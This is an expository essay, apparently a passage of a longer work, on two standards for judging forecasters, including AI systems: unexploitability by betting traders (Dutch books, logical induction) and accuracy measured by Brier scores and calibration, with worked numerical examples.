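# Unexploitable and correct: two standards for the beliefs and judgments of AI systems

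## The two standards and the terms they need

A forecaster is any person, market or program that states probabilities or numerical estimates. Examples include a weather service that gives rain a 70% chance, a language model that puts the chance of a recession at one in five, and a safety team that estimates how likely a new AI system is to deceive its users. One can judge a forecaster by whether anybody could make money betting against its probabilities, or by whether those probabilities match the truth. The betting test goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. A meteorologist introduced the best-known score for closeness to the truth in 1950. It is not obvious whether a forecaster that passes one test must also pass the other.

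The question matters in practice because the betting test can often be applied without knowing the correct answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes checking AI models for consistency using only their own responses. For example, anyone can check today whether the probabilities stated about an AI system's safety in five years are consistent with each other, even though nobody can yet check whether the system will behave safely then.

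### Probabilities as prices

A bet on a claim can be represented as a share that pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A forecaster that gives the claim a probability of 50% values the share at 50 cents, and in the idealised set-up it will buy or sell at that price. A trader is a rule for buying and selling such shares at the forecaster's prices. For example, "Buy one share in rain whenever it costs less than 60 cents" is a trader. On a day when the forecaster gives rain 50%, this trader buys a share for 50 cents, then gains 50 cents if it rains and loses 50 cents if it doesn't. A claim is settled once it is known to be true or false, and the share then pays out.

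Some prices let a trader profit without knowing anything about the weather. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) considers two events, one of which includes the other. For example, rain tomorrow includes heavy rain tomorrow. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to heavy rain and only 55% to rain. A trader sells the forecaster a share in heavy rain for 95 cents and buys a share in rain from the forecaster for 55 cents, which leaves the trader with 40 cents. If it rains heavily, the trader owes a dollar on one share and collects a dollar on the other. If it rains lightly, the trader owes nothing and collects a dollar. If it stays dry, neither share pays. The trader ends up at least 40 cents ahead in every case. A set of bets that is made at the forecaster's own prices and earns the trader a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

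A forecaster is coherent when its probabilities are consistent with some single probability distribution. It would be coherent if it gave 60% to heavy rain and 90% to rain, since the chances then divide into 60% heavy rain, 30% light rain and 10% no rain. A theorem that goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti connects coherence to betting. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives a version for finite collections of events, in which the stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists.

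Coherence rules out a Dutch book. If all the prices come from one probability distribution, every bet averages zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A quantity that averages zero cannot be positive in every case. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this result to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.) The converse, that every incoherent forecast allows a Dutch book, follows from geometry. Each way the day could turn out can be written as a pair of numbers, the first for "heavy rain" and the second for "rain", with 1 for true and 0 for false: (1, 1) for heavy rain, (0, 1) for light rain, and (0, 0) for a dry day. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these pairs, and they fill a triangle. The forecast (0.95, 0.55) lies outside the triangle, so a straight line can separate the two. The direction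 perpendicular to that line gives the trader's bets, which are to sell heavy rain and buy rain.

The same geometry gives a measure of incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar show that the largest profit a trader can guarantee per share traded equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance means the largest change to any one probability. Here the profit is 20 cents per share, and moving each probability by 20 points, to 75%, restores coherence.

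Critics of the betting test stress that an incoherent forecaster need not lose any money. It can decline to bet, or it may never meet a clever opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that an opponent could take the other side of the same bets and hand the forecaster a sure gain. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, repeats the older complaint that belief aims at truth while betting aims at money. These are good objections to the idea that incoherence is irrational because it is expensive. They do little to undermine bets as a test for incoherence, because whether a Dutch book exists depends only on the stated numbers, even if nobody places the bets.

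Norton's other, more fundamental objection is that the set-up assumes the forecaster will buy and sell at the same price. A cautious forecaster might buy a share in rain only at 40 cents or less and sell it only at 60 cents or more. This forecaster has a range rather than a probability, so de Finetti's theorem in its usual form, which covers forecasters that commit to a single number, does not apply to it.

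### Exploiting a coherent forecaster

A trader exploits a forecaster by gaining without limit from it while never risking more than a fixed amount. Over time, a trader can do this even to a coherent forecaster, whose prices allow no Dutch book. Suppose it rains nine days in ten, and every morning a forecaster gives 50% to rain and 50% to a dry day. The two prices sum to one, so they allow no Dutch book. A trader starts with one dollar and each day stakes a tenth of its money on rain. Its money grows by a tenth on a wet day and shrinks by a tenth on a dry one, so ten days with nine wet ones multiply it by 1.1⁹ × 0.9, or about 2.1. The trader never risks more than its original dollar, and its winnings grow without limit.

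A forecaster is unexploitable when no trader in a stated class can exploit it. Any claim that a forecaster is unexploitable must name the class, because a trader that already knew tomorrow's weather could exploit even a forecaster whose 90% forecast was the best anyone could make from the available data.

Bets can also exploit the way a forecaster changes its mind. A forecaster has the martingale property when the average of its future probabilities, as it judges them now, equals its present probability. Say it gives a claim 60% today and expects tomorrow's news to move that figure to 80% or to 40%, with equal chances. The average is 60%, as it should be. Had it expected 80% or 50%, the average would be 65%, and by the forecaster's own reckoning a trader could buy at 60 cents today and sell for 65 cents, on average, tomorrow. (A belief that swings up and down more than the uncertainty it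 resolves can justify shows excess movement, a fault familiar from stock prices.)

A closely related principle in philosophy, called Reflection, says that given that one will later assign a claim probability *r*, one should assign it *r* now. Averaging over the possible values of *r* gives the martingale property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a well-known counterexample. A woman ate spaghetti last night and is nearly certain of it. She knows that in a year she will have forgotten, and will then give the claim a probability of about 10%, because she eats spaghetti one night in ten. It would be absurd for her to lower her confidence today. It is therefore reasonable to require the martingale property of a forecaster that expects to learn, but not if it expects to forget or to have its judgment impaired.

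### The problem of logical omniscience

Coherence requires more than the weather examples show. Under the laws of probability, every logical truth has probability 1, and whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim itself. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the consequence with a digit of pi. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that fact follows from any claim, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent forecaster must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the coherent probability is 0. A sensible person would say 10% before doing the calculation, but that is incoherent either way. The Dutch book against it is a single bet, in which a trader that has worked out the digit buys the share at 10 cents if the digit is a 7 and sells it at 10 cents if it is not.

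Full coherence thus requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one already knows. For one digit of pi, this only takes computing time, but in general it is impossible because there is no decision procedure for logical truth, that is, no program that can correctly determine for every sentence whether it is a logical truth. Falling short of omniscience also doesn't seem unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because they haven't heard that it was proved.

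To profit from the 10%, a trader must carry out the calculation that the forecaster has not. If the digit is so far along that no permitted trader can compute it, or find any useful pattern, before the bet closes, a price of 10 cents favours neither buyer nor seller. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken the ban on Dutch books by admitting only traders whose strategies a computer can generate in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed. A forecaster with limited computing power has some hope of avoiding exploitation by traders who are limited too.

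### Two meanings of "correct"

The digit of pi also shows that people who call a probability correct may mean either that it matches the outcome or that the evidence best supports it. If the digit is a 7, then 100% matches the outcome and 10% does not. Yet for someone who has not done the calculation, 10% is the best-supported probability and 100% is a lucky guess. For a fair coin, the evidence supports only 50%, which matches neither outcome. "Correct" will mean matching the truth or, where the truth is out of reach, stating the best-supported probability.

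Meteorologists had the same difficulty grading forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast made with certainty scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong. Brier's original version added the squared differences for both rain and no rain, so its scores are twice as large.

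Under this score, a forecaster expects to do best by announcing what it believes. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster that believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 if it announces 60% and 0.2425, which is worse, if it announces 65%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this feature proper. It serves both senses of "correct" because the best possible score goes to certainty that comes true, and a forecaster that cannot be certain expects to do best by stating what it thinks. Accuracy means closeness to outcomes on a measure like this one.

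A forecaster is calibrated when, among the claims it gives probability *p*, a share of about *p* turn out true. For example, it should rain on about three of ten days given a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell wet days from dry ones. In the ten forecasts that Brier used as an illustration, rain fell three times, so anyone who had stated 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. The actual forecasts partly distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones and scored better, at about 0.095. The Brier score can be split into parts, one for calibration and another for the ability to tell cases apart.

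### Two forecasters compared

Coherence does bring some accuracy. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) recount in *Dominating countably many forecasts* that de Finetti also defined coherence without betting. Under this definition, a set of forecasts is coherent if no rival set gets a better Brier score in every possible case. Predd and colleagues proved that, under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent rival that scores better in every possible case, and no coherent forecast has such a rival. But the guaranteed improvement can be tiny, and the result doesn't establish how the incoherent forecaster compares with other coherent ones.

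Suppose forecaster A gives an event 90% and its complement 12%, and the event happens. A's mean Brier score over the two claims is 0.0122, which is excellent. Yet a trader could have sold A a share in the event for 90 cents and a share in its complement for 12 cents. Exactly one of the shares pays a dollar, so the trader keeps 2 cents whether or not the event happens. Forecaster B gives 50% to each side. A trader who sells B both shares collects a dollar and pays out a dollar, so there is no Dutch book, but B's Brier score is worse, at 0.25.

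| Forecaster | Event | Complement | Trader's sure gain | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 12% | 2 cents | 0.0122 | 0.7922 |
| A, made coherent | 89% | 11% | none | 0.0121 | 0.7921 |
| B | 50% | 50% | none | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Taking a percentage point off each of A's probabilities removes the Dutch book and improves the score by 0.0001 whether or not the event happens, so incoherence reduced A's accuracy by only that much. B is already coherent and scores about twenty times worse than A. This comparison doesn't depend on one lucky outcome. If events of this kind happen nine times in ten, A's long-run average is about 0.09, still far better than B's 0.25. A coherent forecaster can also do much worse than B. Andrews and Sarkar mention one that is certain every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. No one can make a Dutch book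 against it, but it will almost surely get the worst possible score.

However, the absence of a Dutch book protects B only from traders that require a sure profit from every event. If similar events occur every day and nine in ten of them happen, B is in the same position as the forecaster that gave rain a 50% chance every morning. A trader that starts with one dollar and keeps betting on the event will exploit B without limit. If the class of traders includes this one, B is no longer unexploitable, and it would have to learn how often the event happens to satisfy the larger class.

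## Logical induction: what follows when no efficient trader can profit

The larger the class of traders that must not exploit a forecaster, the more the forecaster has to learn. Garrabrant and colleagues chose the class of all polynomial-time traders. They found that a forecaster none of these traders can exploit must get a great deal right in the long run, though it has to get almost nothing right by any particular date.

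### Proofs, prices and trades

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, such as claims about the digits of pi or the output of a computer program. It works alongside what Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process, a slow but reliable program that publishes a finite list of proven sentences each day and never withdraws one. In their standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The inductor is meant to give provable sentences high probabilities long before they appear on the list.

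The forecaster is a program that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the resulting sequence of prices a market. Each day, a trader has polynomial time to write out a strategy, which states how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including that day's. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) notes that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. With a stricter time limit on traders, the forecaster would need less computation but miss more patterns.

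A trader can profit without an opinion on whether a sentence is true, as with a Dutch book. For example, it can buy a sentence at 40 cents and sell its double negation, which is true in exactly the same cases, at 45 cents. The claims don't have to be mathematical. The framework only needs claims that can be true or false and a process that reports facts about them over time, so Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that it could also learn to predict images from a webcam.

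### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

The amount a trader buys or sells must be a continuous function of the prices, with no sudden jumps. The framework depends on this restriction.

To see why, let X be the sentence "The price of X today is below 50 cents." (Logicians have known how to construct self-referring sentences like this since Gödel.) If the price is below 50 cents, X is true and a share is worth a dollar. Otherwise, X is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise makes money at every possible price, so no forecaster could protect itself against this trader.

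A trader with a continuous strategy cannot do this. If it buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents, it does neither at some price in between. In effect, it can only read prices to limited precision. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if there is one such sentence for each day, the price of the day's sentence converges to 50 cents. If the sentences refer to 80 cents instead, the price converges to 80 cents and lies so close to it that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on.

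### Exploitation

Suppose the market sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the sentence appears on the list of proofs, the list does not rule out that the shares are worthless. If the proof arrives on day *t*, the trader has risked at most 50 cents times *t*. From then on, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

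The general definition also has to put a value on shares in claims that are not yet settled. On day *n*, consider every way of labelling all sentences true or false that agrees with the day's list and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives the trader's cash and shares some total value, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a plausible assessment of its net worth. If *W* stands for a labelling and *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on for the trades made each day, these are the numbers

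*W*(*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ), for every day *n* and every labelling *W* that fits the list for day *n*.

A trader exploits the market if this whole collection of numbers is bounded below but not above. The lower bound excludes a gambler who keeps doubling the stakes. The condition of having no upper bound is easier to meet, because the trader needs to exceed each possible bound under only one labelling.

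Under this definition, a trader can profit from claims that nobody will ever settle. Suppose it buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for five dollars in total. If the list then shows that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least ten dollars under every remaining labelling, so the trader is at least five dollars ahead even if neither sentence is ever proved.

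A market is a logical inductor when no polynomial-time trader exploits it. It isn't obvious that any program could meet this standard, since there are infinitely many such traders and each might exploit a different weakness.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm receives the traders' strategies before it sets the day's prices. Suppose there are only two traders and one sentence, with price *p*. One trader buys 0.6 − *p* shares, so it sells when the price is above 60 cents. The other buys 2 × (0.3 − *p*) shares. Their combined demand is 1.2 − 3*p* shares, which is zero when the price is 40 cents. At that price the first trader buys a fifth of a share and the second sells a fifth, so they are in effect betting against each other and the algorithm has nothing at stake.

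With many sentences, the same idea requires a theorem. Any set of prices can be adjusted by adding to each sentence's price the number of shares the combined traders would buy at those prices (or subtracting the number they would sell), while keeping every price between 0 and 1. This adjustment varies continuously with the prices because the trades do, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined traders buy a sentence only if its price is already a dollar and sell one only if its price is zero, and neither trade can make a profit.

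The algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to such a fixed point that the combined traders gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whatever turns out to be true. Their total gain over all days is less than a dollar.

The last step is to combine infinitely many traders into one. The algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and cuts off any program that overruns its limit. The resulting numbered list includes every polynomial-time trader, and only the first *n* traders take part on day *n*. Each trader takes part in many versions, one that can lose at most $1, one that can lose at most $2, and so on. The algorithm divides the trades of trader *k* with loss limit *b* by 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so all the versions together can never lose more than $2.

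Now suppose some efficient trader could exploit the market. One of its versions would then gain without limit, even after the scaling. The others could offset at most $2 of those gains, so the combined traders would also gain without limit. But they gain less than a dollar in total, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

This algorithm proves that logical inductors exist, but it is impractical for forecasting. It finds its prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way it updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". It also makes no decisions, which later work on bounded rational inductive agents addresses.

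### From no profit to correct beliefs

The theorems about logical inductors share a method of proof, which is to assume that the beliefs have a certain fault and then describe an efficient trader that would exploit a market with that fault. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the fault cannot occur.

If the price of a sentence never settles and keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader can buy a share each time the price is low and sell it each time the price is high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle. In the full proof, the trader keeps its trades continuous by starting to buy at 45 cents and building up to a whole share at 40 cents, and it sells in the same gradual way. It also never owns more than one share. Otherwise it might buy ten shares in one cycle, a hundred in the next and a thousand in the one after, and its possible losses would have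 no limit even though every batch would make a profit. This trader exploits the market, so in a logical inductor the price of every sentence must converge.

If no efficient trader can profit, the price of every provable sentence must converge to a dollar and the price of every refutable sentence must converge to zero. If a provable sentence's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the proof was on the list and the price had nearly stopped moving, then buy a share every day and gain about 10 cents on each. The trader wouldn't have to detect when to start, because the class of efficient traders includes one with the right date written into its program. The same argument, with selling in place of buying, applies to refutable sentences.

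Similar trades force the limiting prices to be consistent with one another. If two sentences provably cannot both be true, and their prices settle at 30 and 20 cents, then the price of "one or the other" must settle at 50 cents. If it settled at 60 cents, a trader could sell that share every day and buy the two separate ones, keeping 10 cents each time because the payouts cancel. A 1964 theorem by Haim Gaifman shows that these conditions are enough to make the limiting prices coherent. So a logical inductor approaches coherence over time, though no program can achieve it at the start.

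A program could easily get provable sentences right in the limit by pricing every sentence at zero until a proof arrived and then raising the price to a dollar. A logical inductor differs from such a program because it learns patterns before the proofs arrive.

Suppose a very slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. For each number *n*, the sentence "On input *n*, the program returns 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down. Running the program on that input would prove the sentence, but the run may take far longer than *n* days. The provability induction theorem guarantees that the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* still converges to a dollar as *n* grows.

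The trader behind this theorem buys one share of the *n*th sentence when it costs less than, say, 95 cents on day *n*. It holds the share until the program has finished running, and only then looks for the next underpriced sentence. Every purchase eventually earns at least 5 cents, and the trader never has more than a dollar at risk. If the market underpriced the sentences infinitely often, this trader would exploit it, however long each wait was. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the forecaster to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might have checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the new ones before he could verify them.

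Logical inductors also learn how claims are related before learning which are true. In the same example, the prices of "the program returns 0", "returns 1" and "returns 2" on input *n* add up to close to a dollar on day *n*, once *n* is large enough. If the total kept being noticeably more or less than a dollar, a trader could profit by selling or buying one share of each. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices will eventually total about three dollars, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

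When no pattern helps to predict individual claims, the prices converge to the frequency with which the claims are true. Suppose one claim each day is that a particular, extremely distant digit of pi is a 7, and suppose no efficient rule for picking out claims, even one that uses the prices, can select a set in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. The day's price then converges to 10 cents. If it kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could buy at those times and make 2 cents a share on average. The prices become correct in the sense that they approach the best-supported probability.

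A logical inductor also comes to have the martingale property. For any claims that an efficient program can list, the gap between its current probability and the value it expects that probability to have later shrinks towards zero. A related theorem shows that it learns to trust its later self. Roughly, its probability for a claim, on the assumption that it will later give the claim more than 95%, is at least about 95%. The precise version makes an exception for self-referring sentences like X, where knowing the later probability exactly would reveal whether the sentence is true.

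### Calibration and the clusters example

Provability induction shows that a logical inductor finds patterns that exist. We also want to know that it doesn't infer false ones. For instance, when it repeatedly assigns claims a probability of about 80%, are about 80% of them true?

The recurring calibration theorem applies to an efficiently listed sequence of claims, each of which has a proof or refutation. If the forecaster prices infinitely many of them at about 80% on their day, and the share of those claims that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. If the share never converges, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning to about 80%.

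Calibration alone is a weak requirement, which even a forecaster with no knowledge of its subject can satisfy. A forecaster could also cheat by giving 80% to claims it knows to be true, to offset other claims it gave 80% too readily. A stronger theorem, recurring unbiasedness, makes this kind of cheating harder. It applies to any infinite selection of claims that an efficient rule can make, including rules that use the prices, such as one that selects only claims priced above 50%. Over any such selection, the average difference between price and truth (counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0) either converges to zero or keeps returning to values near zero. If an efficient rule could pick out the claims that the cheat knew to be true, the average difference over those claims would stay at 20 points.

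Garrabrant and colleagues explain the hedge with an example in which the right probabilities look badly wrong. They arrange claims in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the claims in a cluster are true if a certain digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. After the first few clusters, the digits are so far along that nobody can compute them, so the best-supported probability for each of those claims is 50%. If no efficient rule can predict the digits, a logical inductor's prices converge to 50%.

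Suppose the clusters happen to alternate between true and false. A forecaster that gives every claim 50% then has the following record.

| Clusters so far | Latest cluster | Claims so far | True claims so far | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | false | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 3 | true | 111 | 101 | 91% |
| 4 | false | 1,111 | 101 | 9% |
| 5 | true | 11,111 | 10,101 | 91% |

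The latest cluster makes up just over 90% of all the claims so far, so the share of true claims swings between about 9% and 91% forever. Each swing lasts ten times as long as the one before. The share passes through 50% during each swing, which is all that recurring calibration requires. Someone who checked the record after the third cluster might advise the forecaster to raise its probabilities to 91%. On the next thousand claims, which are all false, following this advice would give a Brier score of 0.83, compared with 0.25 for staying at 50%.

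The forecaster cannot learn from its record here because the claims in a cluster are either all true or all false, and it has to price them all before it finds out about any of them. A theorem called unbiasedness from feedback covers selections that avoid this problem. If the selected claims are far enough apart that an efficient program can work out how each one turned out before the forecaster has to price the next, the average difference between price and truth converges to zero, without qualification. In the clusters example, this would require selecting one claim and waiting until its digit is known before selecting another, by which time a huge number of clusters would have gone by. An evaluator who treats a billion linked claims as a billion separate tests will misjudge a good forecaster, and with clusters like these, waiting for more data does not help.

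### Sentences that nobody can settle

Some sentences never appear on the list of proofs, and neither do their negations. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, one example is the sentence that states its consistency. A bet on such a sentence never pays out, so the criterion constrains its price much less.

The criterion does rule out certainty about undecidable sentences. Suppose the price of one sank towards zero. A trader could spend 50 cents on one share once the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another once it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar in total but would collect more and more shares. Since no proof ever rules the sentence out, there would always be a labelling under which every share was worth a dollar. The limiting price must therefore stay above zero, and the same argument in reverse shows that it must stay below a dollar. Garrabrant and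 colleagues also show that the shorter an undecidable sentence's shortest description, the further its limiting price must stay from both extremes.

The criterion leaves a lot of freedom within these bounds, provided that the limiting prices are coherent. Two logical inductors using the same axioms can settle on different probabilities for the same undecidable sentence, and neither can be exploited.

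An unexploitable forecaster may never fully match the truth. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then the sentence stating its consistency is true, yet a logical inductor that relies on those axioms will never approach certainty about it. The inductor does become confident of every finite version of the sentence. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, it learns to expect by day *n* that no proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols reaches a contradiction.

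One might also want a forecaster that sees a general claim hold in case after case to approach certainty that it always holds. Logical induction does not guarantee this. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Sawin and Demski (2013) that no program can even approximate beliefs that have this property, avoid unjustified certainty, and meet a weak form of coherence. The gap is therefore not specific to their criterion.

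### No deadline, and no guarantee for any single day

All of the theorems above describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every logical inductor, no computable formula can give a deadline for each provable sentence and each margin of error. For a margin of one cent, the deadline would be a day by which the sentence's price has risen above 99 cents to stay.

If such a formula existed, a program could decide whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof. The other would look for a day, later than the formula's deadline for some margin of error, on which the price was still too low. If the sentence has a proof, the first search succeeds. If it doesn't, its price settles below a dollar, so the second succeeds. But no algorithm can decide provability in a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic, however fast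 the computer, so the formula cannot exist.

A logical inductor can also make any finite number of mistakes. If its prices on day 23 are changed so that every sentence, including 1 + 1 = 2, has a price of zero, it is still a logical inductor. A trader can make a large profit that day, but the profit is finite, and exploitation requires unlimited gains. The same holds for changes to the first million days. Any finite record of prices, however absurd, could therefore be the start of a logical inductor's record, so nobody can tell from a forecaster's past forecasts whether it meets the criterion. The criterion constrains the whole infinite sequence but no single forecast, which is a serious limitation for anyone who has to make a safety decision only once.

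### The dispute over finite times

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Critics think the problem is in the criterion itself, which depends only on whether a trader's gains are finite, not on how large they become before the prices adjust. The prices eventually fit each pattern, but there may be no day by which they fit all of them. On day *n* the algorithm has taken into account only the first *n* traders on a list whose order is arbitrary.

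The critics also imagine changing the algorithm so that it stops adding traders after some astronomically large number. The proofs of its general guarantees would no longer work, but every price that anyone could live to see would be the same. So if the algorithm did give good forecasts within a human lifetime, the reason would have to be something other than the criterion. They compare this to solving an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order, which eventually comes as close to the solution as one likes but is not a good method.

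Defenders answer that much of theoretical computer science is about the long run, and that it helps to know a standard can be met at all before looking for efficient ways to meet it. They also argue that it is unreasonable to require a forecaster to learn all patterns by the same deadline. Such a requirement would mean that after some day no trader could increase its money by more than, say, 1%. But a forecaster with limited computing power will always face questions such as which of a thousand equally plausible values a long calculation will produce. It should give each value a probability of 0.1%. A trader that happens to have the right answer written into its program can then multiply its money by a thousand, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

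The forecaster can also learn many patterns at once. A single efficient trader can watch for a large and growing collection of faults, including incoherent prices, neglected frequencies and overlooked proofs. Once that trader can no longer gain anything substantial, the prices have no serious faults of any of these kinds.

The most useful reply is to ask how much the forecaster's mistakes can cost in total, rather than when they will stop. The algorithm limits this cost. It scales each trader's bets, which acts like giving the trader a starting wealth, and a trader that starts with more influence moves the prices sooner. By construction, trader number *k*, with a loss limit of *b* dollars, can never gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars from the day it joins. For the tenth trader with a limit of $1, that is $6,144. If the list begins with the simplest strategies, the forecaster will correct its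 simplest mistakes at the lowest cost.

This bound guarantees something about finite times, but it comes from the algorithm and the order of its list. The criterion alone permits any losses in the first million days. The bound also weakens quickly down the list, reaching about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth trader. The critics are therefore right about the criterion. The defenders have shown that a particular logical inductor can do better than the criterion requires, but so far only against the first few traders on its list.

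### Why the limiting beliefs would fail

The limiting prices of a logical inductor are coherent, so they give every provable sentence 100% and every refutable sentence 0%. A forecaster that announced these prices from the first day would fail the logical induction criterion, even though it might seem at least as hard to exploit as one that only approaches them.

No program can compute the limiting prices, because it could then separate the provable sentences of Peano arithmetic from the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible. Even if the forecaster could look the prices up, an efficient trader could still exploit it.

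The trader would bet on claims about which the axioms imply nothing, such as the results of an endless series of imaginary coin tosses. Because the prices are coherent, the price of any run of results is the sum of the prices of its two continuations, one with heads next and one with tails, so at least one continuation costs no more than half as much as the run. Always following the cheaper continuation gives an endless series whose first result costs at most 50 cents, its first two results together at most 25 cents, its first three at most 12.5 cents, and so on. A trader that buys one share in each of these runs spends at most a dollar, which is the most it can lose. No proof will ever rule the series out, so there is always a labelling under which every share is worth a dollar, and the trader's possible gains grow without limit as it buys more shares.

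The trader still has to find the series. It cannot switch abruptly to whichever continuation is cheaper, because its trades must vary continuously with the prices. But the original logical inductor is a program, so the trader can run it slowly in the background and use its latest prices as estimates of the limiting ones. Some early estimates will lead the trader to buy the wrong shares, but the forecaster's prices never change, so the trader can sell those shares back for exactly what it paid. It can also check the announced prices to keep its total spending within a fixed amount. If it ignores very small price differences, it will change its choice for each toss only finitely often, and it will end up with shares in longer and longer runs of the right series. This plan fails against the original logical inductor, because prices can move between a purchase and a resale, so mistakes can cost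 money.

The trader never collects its winnings, since nobody will ever settle a claim about imaginary coins. The failure is therefore due as much to how generously the definition values unsettled shares as to any fault in the beliefs. But under the definition that yields all the theorems above, a forecaster could be right about every sentence that has a proof or a refutation, and coherent about all the others, and still be exploitable.

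## Calibration tests and the forecasters who pass them without knowledge

No finite record of prices can show whether a forecaster is a logical inductor. Calibration is much easier to check, since it takes only a list of forecasts and outcomes. But a person who knows nothing about the weather can be almost sure of passing a calibration test on weather forecasts. The same is true of many stricter tests.

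### What calibration leaves out

In betting terms, calibration protects a forecaster from a small class of traders. If it rains on only 60% of the days when the forecast is 70%, a trader that sells shares for 70 cents on those days, each paying $1 if it rains, earns 10 cents a share on average. No trader that looks only at the day's price can sustain such an average profit against a calibrated forecaster. A trader that also looks at yesterday's weather may still make a large profit.

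The parts that make up the Brier score show what calibration misses. Sort the days into groups that share a forecast. Reliability is the average squared difference between each day's forecast and the share of wet days in its group, so a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero (despite the name, lower is better). Resolution is the average squared difference between the share of wet days in each group and the share over all days, so it is high when the groups differ a lot. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. If a share *a* of all days are wet, it equals *a*(1 − *a*). Then

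Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Within a group of cases given the same forecast, the average squared distance from the forecast to the outcomes equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance from the forecast to their average. Over all groups, the Brier score is therefore reliability plus the average variance within groups. That average equals the total variance (uncertainty) minus the variance between groups (resolution), so the Brier score is reliability plus uncertainty minus resolution.

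*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses the example of a place where it rains every other day. Half of all days are wet, so the uncertainty is 0.25 for every forecaster.

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

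The forecasters in the top two rows are both perfectly calibrated, though one is always right and the other is no help. The forecaster that alternates between 75% and 25% fails the calibration test, yet its Brier score is four times better than that of "50% every day". The forecaster in the last row is always wrong but has as much resolution as the perfect one. It separates the days perfectly but labels them the wrong way round, so anyone who noticed could reverse its forecasts and always be right.

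Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. However, the Brier score has no natural pass mark. A score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect when a fair coin decides the weather, but it is very poor when wet and dry days follow each other in strict alternation. Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration* that such scores are good for comparing two forecasters, but to judge one forecaster alone the tester must already know how predictable the weather is. Calibration has the advantage of a fixed target, since a forecaster that states the true probabilities will have a reliability close to zero in any climate.

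### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the weather. If the forecaster never randomizes, this opponent, whom later work calls the rainmaker, can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then at least 50 percentage points away from how often it rains on the days with that forecast.

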